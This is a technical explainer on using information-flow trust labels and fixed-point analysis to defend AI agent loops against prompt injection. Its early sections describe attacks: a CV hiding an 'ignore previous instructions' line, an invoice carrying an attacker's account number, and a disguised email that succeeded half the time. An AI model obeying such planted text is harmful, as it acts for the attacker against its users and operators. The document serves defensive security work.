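# Fixed-point reasoning about trust labels in AI agent loops

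## How an agent loop works and what a trust label says

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a task and lets it use tools to search the web, read a mailbox, run a command or send money, step after step, until the task is done. Much of what the agent reads comes from strangers. A trust label is a mark on a piece of data showing which kinds of source may have influenced it. The program can use these labels to hold back a payment that an outsider may have influenced.

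Working out the labels is straightforward for a program that runs once from top to bottom. But an agent runs in a loop and reads what it wrote earlier, so the label on one piece of data may depend on labels that depend on it in turn. The usual way to resolve this circularity is to look for a fixed point, an assignment of labels that stays the same after another pass through the loop.

Trust labels come from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do and why, reports that recent defences increasingly treat the safety of tool use as an information-flow problem.

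### The loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact description of the agent loop. The program around the model sends it the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model answers with either text for the user or a request to call a particular tool with particular arguments. That request is only text, and the program decides whether to act on it. If it does, it runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a final response.

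A model's context is all the text it receives in one query. In the simplest agent, the context is the entire conversation: the developer's standing instructions, the user's task, and then alternating tool requests and results.

Costa and colleagues divide the agent loop into a planning loop and a planner. The planner takes the latest message and returns one of three actions: query the model with a given history, call a tool, or finish. The planning loop carries out the action and passes the resulting message back to the planner. This division is useful because the planner alone determines what enters the context. Their basic planner includes everything, while more careful planners withhold some tool results from the model. They treat a tool as a function that reads and writes a shared datastore as well as returning a result, so one call can both add a message to the conversation and change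 a file or database record.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put the dependence into a formula. The agent's action at step t is a random draw

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t )

where f is the language model, p the user's prompt, Tr_{t−1} the record of all earlier actions and what came back from them, and M_t the agent's memory. Whatever stands to the right of the bar can shape the action. The action and its result then join the record, and so stand to the right of the bar at the next step. Siu and colleagues count text that the agent itself generated among its inputs, and the agent among its sources. An agent's own words are therefore no safer than the material it had in front of it when it produced them.

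### Prompt injection, and why some defences look at origin

Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to follow instructions in text the agent was only meant to read. The name dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

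Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers fixed it with queries that keep commands strictly separate from data. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the preceding text, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way the database attack was.

Filtering out incoming text that looks like an attack is not enough, as OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains. Successful attacks now resemble social engineering more than crude commands, so spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack, an email disguised as routine follow-up on a company restructuring, which worked half the time in tests with a particular user request. OpenAI adds that most of the attempts it knows of to extract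 secrets from ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. Training therefore helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse every time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data. The paper recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforcing the rules outside it.

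Inspection has a second weakness that better classifiers would not remove. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that an attacker can do harm without writing any instructions. Suppose an agent reads an invoice and pays it, as the user wished, but the account number on the invoice belongs to the attacker. The agent does what the user asked at every step, and the only thing in the text that a filter could find is the account number.

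This makes it appealing to track provenance, meaning where data came from, instead of judging the data's content. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) contrast provenance with inspection, which they call an arms race in which every detector leads to a new evasion. The account number above came from an outside document, however innocent it looks. The drawback is that a provenance check treats a harmless web page and a poisoned one alike.

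### Labels, their order and the join

Denning (1976) worked out the mathematics of such labels in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, with the aim of protecting secrets. A military computer must keep information in a highly classified file from reaching a less classified one, even indirectly through several programs. Denning describes a system by its storage objects, the processes that move information among them, a set of security classes (which the agent literature calls labels), a relation specifying which class may flow into which, and an operator that gives the class of a result computed from two inputs.

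Denning argues that a designer has little freedom in choosing the relation and the operator, because most choices contradict themselves. If data may flow from class A to class B, and from B to C, then it must be free to flow from A to C, since two permitted steps already take it there. Similar reasoning fixes the class of a combined result. Each input must be able to flow into that class, because it would be absurd to allow c := a + b while forbidding c := a, which is the same assignment with b set to zero. And if a and b may each flow into some class separately, their combination may flow there too, because a program could copy them over one at a time and combine them on arrival. The only class that meets both conditions is the lowest one above both inputs, called their least upper bound, or join. For the purposes of agent security, a lattice is an ordered set of labels in which any two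 have a join. (A full lattice also has greatest lower bounds, but Costa and colleagues note that they never need them.) Denning's lattices are also finite, so a label that never falls can rise only a finite number of times.

The usual symbols are ⊑ for "is no higher than" and ⊔ for the join. The simplest trust label, taint, is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. The join of T with T is T, and the join of anything with U is U.

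A higher label thus means less trusted data. This follows from Denning's rule that data may move upward but never downward, which lets trusted data go anywhere but keeps untrusted data out of places reserved for trusted data. Some authors prefer the opposite order. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) ranks "suspicious" below "trusted" and combines labels by taking the greatest label below both, so its labels fall during a run where Denning's would rise. The two schemes are identical once the order is reversed, so any result proved for one also holds for the other.

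Two values are often too few. A shop may let a customer's own messages, but not a web page, influence a refund, yet taint labels both U. A finer label is a set of sources. Data from a customer's email carries {customer}, data from a web page carries {web}, and a summary of the two carries {customer, web}. The join is set union, and a larger set is a higher label. Denning's paper already contains a lattice of this shape, with medical, financial and criminal records as the elements. Costa and colleagues use sets of possible writers: if A, B or C could have written one text and B, C or D another, any of the four could have contributed to the combined text.

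In the mirror case, confidentiality, the label lists who may read the data, and combining data shrinks the list. Combining a document labeled {A,B,C} with one labeled {B,C,D} gives the label {B,C}, because only B and C may read both. Fewer readers means a higher label. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for developers, shows how this can catch a leak that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer the unanswered mail in an inbox. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who may not see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both messages, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, and the agent may not send it to Marco on its own authority.

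An agent can carry both sorts of label as a pair and take the join of each half separately. Girrens and Wang trace the secrecy half to Bell–LaPadula and the integrity half to Biba, both classic security models. Integrity is the security term for trustworthiness.

Nobody can yet reliably trace how each input influences a language model's output, so Costa and colleagues cautiously give each response the join of the labels on everything in the query. One untrusted page in the context is enough to make the response untrusted, even if the page had no effect on it. The label U on a sentence therefore means only that the system cannot rule out an outsider's influence, not that the sentence is false or malicious.

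### Sinks and policies

Labels offer protection only when code enforces rules based on them. A sink is an action, such as sending money or email, whose inputs must have labels that satisfy a condition set by a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if the label on the decision to act, joined with the labels on all the arguments, is T. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

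The trust policy covers the decision as well as the arguments. In Girrens and Wang's invoice case, the decision to pay comes from the user and is trusted, but the untrusted account number is enough to stop the payment.

Ordinary code that the model cannot override checks each call just before the tool runs. Microsoft's version can allow the call, block it, or ask a person. An experimental feature of GitHub Copilot CLI, a terminal-based coding agent, keeps a single label for the whole context, updates it whenever a tool result arrives, and attaches it to every tool call. David C repeats a rule of thumb with much the same effect, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes a party's information should have no more privileges than that party.

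### How output comes back as input

In an agent, data flows forward from sources through the model to sinks, but it also flows back by four routes. Without those routes, working out the trust labels would take no more than one pass.

The context is the most direct route, since every request and every result stays in the conversation for the next query. Stores are another route, because a tool can write a file or a database record on one turn and a tool can read it on a later one. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a command shell for agents that tracks labels, saves each file's label along with the file, so that a command in a later conversation still inherits it. Agents also keep memory between sessions. *MemLineage* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent writes some of the entries itself and a search step later inserts a few of them into a new prompt. The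 last route is through other agents. *AgentKernel* (2026) lists their messages among an agent's inputs and tasks handed to them among its outputs, so two agents that write to each other form a loop that runs through both.

### A support agent with three fields

A small example is enough to show the difficulty. An online shop runs a support agent that can issue refunds, a job in which OpenAI expects any worker, human or machine, to meet people trying to mislead them. The agent keeps three fields of text, called plan, notes and summary, and on every turn it rewrites them in this order:

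```
plan    := model(notes)
notes   := model(summary)
summary := model(page)
```

Here `page` is a web page that the agent fetches, and `plan` determines whether the agent issues a refund. The refund is the sink, and the shop's policy requires `plan` to be trusted.

Two simplifications ensure that text can influence a field only through the assignments above. First, each of the three steps runs in a fresh context containing only the shop's trusted instructions and the one field or page the step needs, so no text carries over through a shared conversation. Second, the shop fixes the number of turns in advance, so nothing on the page can change when the agent stops.

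At the start, the shop has filled in all three fields itself, and they are trusted. Only the page is untrusted. Within a single turn, the page reaches only `summary`, which is the last field the agent writes. The step that writes `plan` never has the page in its context. The problem is to decide what label `plan` should carry.

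## Computing labels before the run with a least fixed point

Reading the support agent's program once, from top to bottom, gives `plan` the wrong label. The first line computes `plan` from `notes`, which the shop wrote, so `plan` is labeled trusted. `notes` is also labeled trusted, and only `summary`, on the last line, depends on the page. A developer who stopped there would allow the refund. But on the second turn, the agent writes `notes` from a summary that the page has influenced, and on the third it writes `plan` from those notes, so from then on whoever controls the page can influence refunds.

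A static analysis computes labels before the run, for every run the program allows. It treats the labels as unknowns in a set of simultaneous equations, because the number of turns is generally not known in advance and so it can't step through them one by one.

### From steps to equations

A transfer function gives the label of a step's output from the labels of its inputs. For a model call, the default is the cautious rule of Costa and colleagues, which joins the labels on everything in the query. A later section covers finer rules. Under the default, the label of `model(notes)` is the join of the labels of the shop's instructions and `notes`. The instructions are trusted, so the result is the label of `notes`.

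Let P, N and S stand for the labels of `plan`, `notes` and `summary` at the start of a turn. At that moment a field holds either the shop's original text or whatever the previous turn wrote. The label has to cover both cases, so it is the join of the two:

```
P = T ⊔ N
N = T ⊔ S
S = T ⊔ U
```

The T on each line is the label of the original text. Joining with T changes nothing here, but in another program a field might start out untrusted.

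The algorithm for solving the equations starts with every label at the lowest value, T. Each pass computes all three right-hand sides from the current labels, then replaces the labels with the results. The algorithm stops when a pass changes nothing.

| Pass | `plan` | `notes` | `summary` |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | T | T | T |
| 1 | T | T | U |
| 2 | T | U | U |
| 3 | U | U | U |
| 4 | U | U | U |

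Pass 4 produces the same labels as pass 3, so these labels are a fixed point. `plan` is untrusted, and the shop's policy forbids the refund.

In this program each pass happens to correspond to a turn, because text from the page moves up one field per turn. If the shop had fixed the number of turns at two, the page could never reach `plan` in a real run, but the analysis would still label `plan` U because the equations contain no turn counter. The shop could get the exact answer by writing out the two turns as six consecutive lines and reading them once, but this is practical only when the number of turns is small and known.

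### The rule for while loops

Hunt and Sands (2006), in *On Flow-Sensitive Security Types*, state the method as a rule for while loops in a small programming language. They had secrets in mind, with public data below secret data. The order has the same shape as trusted below untrusted, so the rule carries over as it stands:

```
Γ'ᵢ ⊢ E : tᵢ        p ⊔ tᵢ ⊢ Γ'ᵢ {C} Γ''ᵢ        for 0 ≤ i ≤ n
----------------------------------------------------------------
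                 p ⊢ Γ {while E C} Γ'ₙ

where   Γ'₀ = Γ      Γ'ᵢ₊₁ = Γ''ᵢ ⊔ Γ      Γ'ₙ₊₁ = Γ'ₙ
```

Γ (gamma) is a table with one label for each variable. C is the body of the loop, and E is the condition that determines whether the loop repeats. `p ⊢ Γ {C} Γ'` means that if the variables have the labels in Γ before C runs, they have the labels in Γ' afterwards. The label tᵢ is the label of E, which is the join of the labels of the variables in E. The label p covers influence through the decision to run the code, known as implicit flow, which a later section explains. Everything above the long line must hold for the conclusion below it to hold.

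The subscript i numbers the successive tables. Γ'ᵢ is the table the analysis assumes at the top of the loop, and Γ''ᵢ is what the body turns it into. The last line of the rule gives the procedure. The analysis starts with the labels on entry to the loop. After each pass, it joins the body's result with the entry labels, because the loop might not run at all. It stops when the next table equals the current one.

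In the support agent, the condition compares a turn counter with a number the shop chose, so p and every tᵢ are T and drop out. The rows from "start" to pass 3 are Γ'₀ to Γ'₃, and the final row is Γ'₄, which equals Γ'₃.

Hunt and Sands also give a shorter, non-iterative version of the rule, which accepts any table Γ that the body maps to itself but gives no method for finding one. They prove that the iterative version finds the lowest table the shorter version accepts.

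### Why the iteration stops, and where

The argument depends on the lattice being finite and the transfer functions being monotone, meaning that an output label never falls when an input label rises. Joins are monotone.

Write F for one whole pass: apply the loop body to a table, then join the result with the entry table Γ. The first pass can't lower anything, because its result includes a join with Γ. So Γ ⊑ F(Γ). Applying F to both sides preserves the order, since F is monotone, and gives F(Γ) ⊑ F(F(Γ)). Repeating this step yields an ascending chain

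Γ ⊑ F(Γ) ⊑ F²(Γ) ⊑ F³(Γ) ⊑ …

in which no label ever falls. Every pass except the last must therefore raise at least one label. If there are v fields, and a label can rise at most h times before reaching the top of the lattice, there can be at most v × h rises. The number h is the height of the lattice. One more pass confirms the result, so v × h + 1 passes always suffice. The support agent has three fields and a lattice of height one, and its four passes are exactly this worst case.

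The same reasoning shows that the iteration ends at the lowest solution. Let Y be any table that satisfies the equations, so F(Y) = Y. Since Y includes the entry labels, Γ ⊑ Y. Applying F any number of times to both sides gives Fᵏ(Γ) ⊑ Y. The iteration therefore never rises above any solution, so the table where it stops is the least fixed point.

### Origins in compilers

Kildall (1973), in *A Unified Approach to Global Program Optimization*, devised the iteration for compilers. A compiler can speed up a program by doing a calculation in advance if the variables involved are known to always have the same values at that point. One of Kildall's examples sets c to 0 before a loop and to 4 at the end of the loop's body. On its first visit to the top of the loop, the algorithm records c as 0. When it returns there after processing the body, c is 4, so it removes c from its pool of known constants.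 Another pass changes nothing, and the algorithm stops.

Kildall's pools shrink, whereas trust labels rise, but the mathematics is the same with the order reversed. Kildall bounds the work by the number of points in the program times the height of the lattice. A corollary is that the order of visits does not affect the result. For the support agent, an analyst could update `summary` first, then `notes`, then `plan`, using each new label immediately. All three labels would reach U in the first pass, and a second pass would confirm them.

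Kildall required the transfer functions to be more than monotone. *Monotone Data Flow Analysis Frameworks* (Kam and Ullman, 1977) showed that monotonicity is enough for the algorithm to halt with a unique result. The paper calls this result the maximum fixed point because it uses the reverse of the order used here, as Kildall did.

In the same year, Denning and Denning built label checking into a compiler in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977). The programmer declares a fixed label for each variable, so the compiler doesn't compute labels and only checks each statement against the declarations. At a while loop, it also checks that the label of the condition may flow into every variable that the body assigns. The compiler needs to read the program only once, even if it has loops, because the declarations are already a proposed solution, and checking a solution takes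 less work than finding one. If the shop declared `summary` untrusted (U) and `plan` trusted (T), no declaration of `notes` would pass, because `notes` would have to be U to receive the summary and T to feed the plan.

Denning and Denning also explain why such checks must reject some harmless programs. A perfect checker would have to decide whether an arbitrary computation ever halts, which no algorithm can do. Their compiler therefore considers every flow specified in the program's text, including flows that no run could carry out. It rejects `if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z` whenever z is not allowed to flow to y, even though the assignment can never happen.

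Declared labels have another drawback: each variable keeps the same label throughout the program. Hunt and Sands give the example of a program that copies a secret into a public variable, then immediately overwrites that variable with zero. Nothing leaks, but a checker with fixed labels rejects the copy. In their system, a variable's label can change from line to line.

### A plan the user rewrites

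That freedom matters when a program replaces suspect text with trusted text. Suppose a member of the shop's staff, who is the agent's user and trusted, now types the plan afresh on every turn:

```
plan    := user
notes   := model(summary)
summary := model(page)
```

The equation for `plan` becomes P = T, and the other two stay the same. Pass 1 raises `summary`, pass 2 raises `notes`, and pass 3 changes nothing, which confirms the fixed point. `plan` stays trusted however long the agent runs, even though text from the page keeps circulating through the other two fields.

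If the shop kept `plan := model(notes)` at the top of the turn and put the reset, `plan := user`, at the bottom, `plan` would be trusted at the start of each turn but untrusted from the model's rewrite until the reset. A refund check would then be sound only between the reset and the model's next rewrite.

An ordinary agent's conversation doesn't benefit from this, because the program adds to it and never replaces it. Let C₀ be the label of the conversation at the start and R the join of the labels on every tool result that the loop might append. The conversation's label C then satisfies C = C₀ ⊔ C ⊔ R, and the least solution is C₀ ⊔ R. If one of the available tools fetches web pages, C is U, and so is the label of every later tool request. This holds even for runs in which the agent never opens a web page, because a static analysis gives one answer for all runs. A monitor, the subject of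 the next section, labels only what has happened.

### Why the lowest solution is the right one

The equations for the support agent have a single solution. Other loops leave a choice. Take an agent that improves a text by alternating between two steps:

```
draft    := model(critique)
critique := model(draft)
```

The shop supplies a trusted first critique, and nothing else enters the loop. D and C now stand for the labels just after each assignment, so the equations are D = T ⊔ C and C = D. Labelling both fields T satisfies them. So does labelling both U, because each field then gets its U from the other. The iteration above starts from T and stays there, but one that started from U and worked downward would stay at U.

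The second answer would stop the agent from doing anything consequential without making it safer, though a cautious developer might prefer it on the principle that a security check should err on the side of refusal. No untrusted source appears anywhere in the program, so the U has no origin outside the circle.

The lower answer is safe. We can prove by induction on turns that, at the start of every turn, each field's label in the solution is at least as high as the true influences on its text require.

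The claim holds before the first turn because the equations include the labels of the initial text. Now suppose it holds at the start of some turn. Each step's output depends only on its inputs, and if the input labels cover the influences on those inputs, the transfer function returns a label that covers the influences on the output. The solution's labels may be higher than necessary, but the transfer function is monotone, so higher input labels can't produce a lower output label. The labels that come out of the turn therefore still cover the true influences. The equations require the solution's labels to be at least as high as these, so the claim holds at the start of the next turn.

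Every solution is sound, and the least one blocks the fewest actions. Hunt and Sands prove the corresponding theorem for their language: the final value of a variable with label t can depend only on variables whose initial labels were t or lower. The theorem covers only runs that finish, so it does not account for the information that a program can reveal by finishing or failing to finish.

The induction assumes that the equations include every input to every step. Suppose the critique step also looks up facts on the web, but the analyst doesn't know this. The correct equation is C = D ⊔ U, and both fields are untrusted. If the equation omits the lookup, both fields get T, and the agent may act on a stranger's text that the analysis labeled trusted.

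Starting from the top wouldn't repair the omission. It would have given U in this loop, but only because the labels of the two fields depend on each other. In the support agent with the typed plan, if an incoming email could fill in the user's form without being declared as an input, the equation would still be P = T. That equation has only one solution, so the lowest and highest answers would be the same and both would be wrong. Some omissions are deliberate. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) follows earlier work in assuming that the user, the planning model and the tools' code are all trusted. Tampering with a tool would therefore also be an undeclared input.

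### Merging early and merging late

Another way to define the right label for `plan` is to work out its label at the end of each path through the program separately, then take the join of the results. Kam and Ullman argue that this join over all paths is what people generally want from such an analysis. A loop has infinitely many paths, so nobody can compute this join by listing them. The fixed-point method instead merges labels wherever paths meet and continues with the merged table.

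Merging branches early can lose information. In Kam and Ullman's example, one branch sets A to 2 and B to 3, and the other sets A to 3 and B to 2. The program then computes C := A + B, which is 5 either way. The algorithm merges the branches before evaluating the sum, so it marks A and B as non-constant and therefore C as well.

The two methods agree when the transfer functions are distributive, that is, when f(x ⊔ y) = f(x) ⊔ f(y). Nielson, Nielson and Hankin (2005) use this condition to define a special class of monotone analyses. The default rule for model calls satisfies it because the order of joins doesn't affect the result. For agents under that rule, the least fixed point therefore equals the join over all paths, and merging early loses no precision.

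A more permissive rule can break the condition. Suppose the shop adds a step that passes on a delivery date only if two reports agree, and labels the date trusted if at least one report is, because somebody who controls one report could suppress the date but not alter it. On one branch the first report comes from the web and the second from staff, and on the other branch the sources are swapped. Each path yields a trusted date. When the branches merge, however, the analysis labels both reports U, and therefore the date too. The rule is monotone, so the analysis still stops and is safe, but it over-taints. Kam and Ullman prove that no algorithm computes the join over all paths for every monotone analysis, so over-tainting cannot always be avoided.

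Even that join includes paths the program can never take. Sharir and Pnueli (1981) point out that most paths through a program's graph don't correspond to any possible execution, and that telling which ones do is undecidable. For example, a support agent that always stops after two turns can never follow the three-turn path.

### Labels that grow for ever

If a label can go on rising indefinitely, the bound of v × h means nothing and the iteration may never end. Pearce (2013), in *A Calculus for Constraint-Based Flow Typing*, ran into this while designing the programming language Whiley. The compiler works out the type of each variable by the same iteration, with types in place of trust labels. This fragment defeats it:

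```
z = {f: 1}
while x < y { z.f = z }
```

Before the loop, z is a record whose field f holds an integer. The body puts the record inside itself, so after one pass f may hold an integer or a record containing an integer. After two passes f may also hold a record containing such a record, and the type grows with every pass. The transfer functions are monotone, but the lattice of types has infinite height. Pearce reported in *Termination of Flow Typing in Whiley* that the compiler went into an infinite loop.

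A finite solution exists, a record whose field holds either an integer or another record of the same kind, but the iteration never reaches it. One remedy is widening, which jumps to a higher guess after a certain number of passes, if necessary to the top of the lattice. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) sets out methods for approximating such infinite sequences. Instead of iterating, Pearce collects constraints on the types and solves them by substitution.

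Trust labels could have the same problem if they recorded how the agent derived a text as well as its sources. In the drafting loop, the label would become "draft from a critique", then "draft from a critique of a draft from a critique", and so on. A label that records only the set of sources stops growing once it includes every source.

*From Exponential to Polynomial-time Security Typing via Principal Types* (Hunt and Sands, 2011) drops the requirement of a finite lattice. The analysis still terminates because its rules only join labels that were present at the start, and a finite number of labels has a finite number of joins. An infinite lattice therefore doesn't prevent termination as long as the transfer functions add no new labels except by joining existing ones.

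### Sets of sources and the cost of nested loops

Labels that are sets of sources also let the developer see why a field is untrusted. Suppose the support agent's second line becomes `notes := model(summary, message)`, where `message` comes from the customer. The equations are then P = N, N = S ∪ {customer} and S = {web}, and every field starts with the empty set. The first pass gives `notes` the label {customer}. The second raises `notes` to {customer, web} and `plan` to {customer}, and the third raises `plan` to {customer, web}. A shop that lets customers but not websites influence refunds can see that it needs to remove the web source. The lattice's height is the number of sources, so with three fields and two sources there are at most six rises instead of three.

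Hunt and Sands showed in 2006 that an analysis using one such lattice can provide the results for all the others. In that lattice, each label is the set of variables whose initial values may have influenced a text. To get the result for another lattice, one looks up the labels of the variables in each set and joins them. They also proved that this is no more precise than analyzing with the other lattice directly. A developer who only needs to know whether `plan` is T or U can therefore use the two-valued lattice, while the single analysis is useful for answering questions about many policies.

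Their 2011 paper uses this lattice to avoid work that grows exponentially with the depth of loop nesting. Otherwise, each pass over an outer loop requires solving the inner loop completely. If each of five nested loops needed four passes, the analysis would go over the innermost body 4⁵ = 1,024 times.

The improved method looks at each loop body once and records which variables depend on which. For the original support agent, one turn gives

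```
plan    ← notes
notes   ← summary
summary ← page
```

while `page` depends only on itself. To find the effect of any number of turns, including none, the method follows the arrows as far as they go and adds each variable's dependence on its own initial value. This operation is the reflexive transitive closure. It gives `plan` the set {plan, notes, summary, page}, and the label of `plan` is the join of the four initial labels, T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U. If the shop later decides to trust the page, it can change one label in the join without repeating the analysis.

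Standard algorithms compute such a closure in time proportional to v³ for v variables. Analyzing a program of size n therefore takes O(nv³) time, which is polynomial no matter how deeply the loops are nested. Hunt and Sands extend the method to procedures that call one another recursively, where the analysis needs at most O(v²) rounds. Agents that hand tasks back and forth have a similar structure.

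### Tools for real agent programs

The support agent's equations were easy to write because its three lines show every flow. In real agent programs, most flows are hidden inside frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. A developer lists a tool in an agent's configuration, and the framework later calls it when the model's output requests it, so the source code contains no ordinary call to follow.

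*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) recovers these hidden connections. Its analyser recognises 143 constructs from five frameworks and turns a program into a graph of agents, prompts, models, tools, memories and control policies. The graph's data edges include tool arguments, tool results, memory reads and writes, and messages between agents. To handle cycles, the analyser follows edges through any number of steps. With two-valued labels, this reachability gives the least fixed point, because a node is untrusted exactly when it can be reached from an untrusted source. A cycle that no untrusted source reaches stays trusted.

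Each agent is a single node in the graph, so anything that flows in may flow out along any edge, much as under the default rule for model calls. The analyser allows for every tool choice the program permits the model to make. But the graph does not represent the order of events, so a field that the user overwrites before each use would still count as reachable.

Wang and colleagues ran the analyser on 5,399 projects and found paths from a prompt to a sensitive tool in 238 (4.4%). The search started from prompts and instructions, so the figure doesn't estimate how many agents a hostile web page could steer. A comparison on 60 projects is more relevant to the induction's assumption about declared inputs. AgentFlow analysed 59 of them and recovered 1,222 data edges, whereas two earlier tools, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar, recovered none. Labels computed on a graph without data edges would never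 rise, so every sink would look safe.

*Agentproof* (2026) defines an extraction of an agent's workflow as correct when the graph contains every step of the program and no invented steps, and has an edge between two steps exactly when the program can pass from one to the other. For trust labels, a missing edge is more serious than an invented one, because it can make the result unsafe, whereas an invented edge causes over-tainting. The definition covers the order of steps, and a label analysis needs the same completeness for the flow of data.

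Completeness is easier to achieve when the developer fixes the workflow in advance. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes graphs with explicit loop nodes and named slots of shared state. A function called a reducer merges simultaneous writes. An analyst can read the equations almost directly from the graph, with one unknown for each slot and a join at each reducer.

Other tools avoid the cycle. The method in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) starts from each sensitive operation, such as running a shell command, and traces its inputs backward through the surrounding code. The trace can end at a parameter that the model fills in, which the method counts as a source. It has no loop to solve because it doesn't track what influenced the model. It therefore can't distinguish a refund that a web page shaped from one that only the user shaped, if the model supplies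 the arguments in both. Cui found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 code repositories and traced 41% of them back to a source. Such a dependency is not necessarily a vulnerability. Of 22 behaviours that Cui reproduced, one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and 20 had adequate guards under the tested conditions.

The checker in Girrens and Wang's SPA goes through an agent's plan in program order. At a loop over a collection, such as a list of emails, it raises the body's control label to cover the collection's label. A single pass in program order is enough when no round of the loop reads what an earlier round wrote. The support agent's loop does read earlier output, so a single pass would produce only the labels from the table's first pass, where `plan` is still trusted.

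Finding the cycles is a separate problem. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for loops that could run forever and pile up costs. Across 6,549 repositories, the tool reported 74 such failures, of which the researchers confirmed 68. In one project, the loop continues as long as the model keeps requesting web searches, and each time it appends the request and a tool message to the history that the model sees next. The tool computes no trust labels, but it recovers the feedback paths from model output to stored state and back, which an analysis of labels must include.

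The model call causes as much trouble as the cycle. Analysers normally need a summary of how each function's output depends on its inputs, but a model has no source code to derive one from. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the analysers CodeQL and Semgrep treat a model's answer as opaque and lose any flow that passes through it. In the equations, this amounts to giving every model call the constant label T, which breaks the induction at its first step.

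Xu and colleagues also tested the default rule, under which every input taints the answer. It scored 47.5% on F1, a measure that falls with both missed flows and false alarms. If the rule missed nothing, as one would expect, about three in ten of its alarms were real. Their own method, which estimates separately for each input whether its content shows up in the answer, scored 81.7%. Such a rule can replace the default in the equations without changing the iteration, provided it is monotone. The soundness of the result then depends on the estimates, because wrongly dismissing an input leaves an inflow out of the equations.

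*Agentic Interpretation* (2026) describes a procedure in which language-model agents act as the transfer functions and revise claims about a program until nothing changes. It reports that current agents are generally neither deterministic nor monotone. The procedure still stops, because the code around the agents returns to a point in the program only when a claim is new or its assessment has strictly risen. The number of claims and the height of the lattice limit how often that can happen. But the proofs that the result is the lowest solution, and that the order of visits doesn't affect it, both assume monotone functions.

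## Updating labels while the agent runs

A monitor is code that updates the labels as the agent works and blocks any action the policy forbids. When a step runs, its inputs already have labels, so the monitor applies the transfer function once and has no equations to solve. This works even when a field depends on its own earlier value, because that value got its label on the previous turn.

### The label-tracking loop

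Costa and colleagues add a monitor to their planning loop. It keeps labels on messages, on the planner's actions, on each argument of a tool call and on each variable in the datastore that the tools share. In the summary below, each name stands for the label of the thing it names:

```
model query   response := history ⊔ tool descriptions

tool call     check the policy against the labels on the call
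              r := choice of tool ⊔ arguments ⊔ everything the tool may read
              result := r

store write   each variable the tool may write := r
```

The tool descriptions come from the developer and are trusted, so in practice a response gets the label of the history. The policy check happens only just before a tool runs, because Costa and colleagues treat model queries and replies to the user as harmless. A developer who disagrees can check every action as soon as the planner returns it.

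A write to the store replaces the old label, so a variable's label can fall when trusted text overwrites untrusted text. This is safe only if the tool overwrites the variable. If the tool might append to the old value or leave it unchanged, the old value has to be treated as one of the tool's inputs.

The basic planner keeps a single label for the whole conversation. Each time a message arrives, the planner joins the message's label into the conversation's label. When the model requests a tool, the choice of tool and all the arguments get the label of the response that contained them.

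One of Costa and colleagues' example tasks is to read the top three emails in a mailbox and send them to someone on Slack. Suppose the policy allows a tool call only if trusted inputs produced it:

| Step | Label of the new message | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user states the task | T | T |
| The model requests `read_emails`, and the check passes | T | T |
| The emails arrive | U | U |
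| The model requests `send_message`, and the check fails | U | U |

The second check fails whatever the emails contain. The formal algorithm then aborts the run. In the experiments, the program instead told the model that the call was blocked, and let the agent continue.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent runtime that takes the same cautious approach to joins. The runtime keeps a label even if the model seems to have ignored the text it came from. It also maintains its own register of sinks, so the model can't make a web address trusted by calling it trusted in a tool argument. An operation with several recipients must declare all of them, because checking only the most convenient one would leave the others unchecked.

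### How far the context label can rise

Let Cₙ be the label of the conversation after the nth tool result, and sₙ the join of the labels on whatever the nth tool read. The model requested that tool in a response labeled Cₙ₋₁, so the result has the label Cₙ₋₁ ⊔ sₙ. Adding the result to the conversation gives

Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ⊔ (Cₙ₋₁ ⊔ sₙ) = Cₙ₋₁ ⊔ sₙ

and, working back to the start,

Cₙ = C₀ ⊔ s₁ ⊔ s₂ ⊔ … ⊔ sₙ.

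The context label is therefore the join of everything the agent has read so far. Kravchenko and colleagues prove the same result for APPA, whose labels pair a set of permitted readers with a level of trust. They call it collapse, because a sequence of updates collapses into one. The order and repetition of reads don't affect the label, and the monitor can store one running label instead of a list.

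The static analysis gave C₀ ⊔ R for the same conversation, where R covers every result the loop might append. Under the monitor, an agent that could open a web page but hasn't keeps a trusted context.

APPA's second proposition gives a limit on how often the label can change. In the order used here, no update lowers the label, and each rise either removes at least one reader or moves trust down by at least one level. With r possible readers and k levels of trust, the label can rise at most r + k − 1 times. In Microsoft's inbox example, with Alex, Priya and Marco as readers and two levels of trust, the limit is four.

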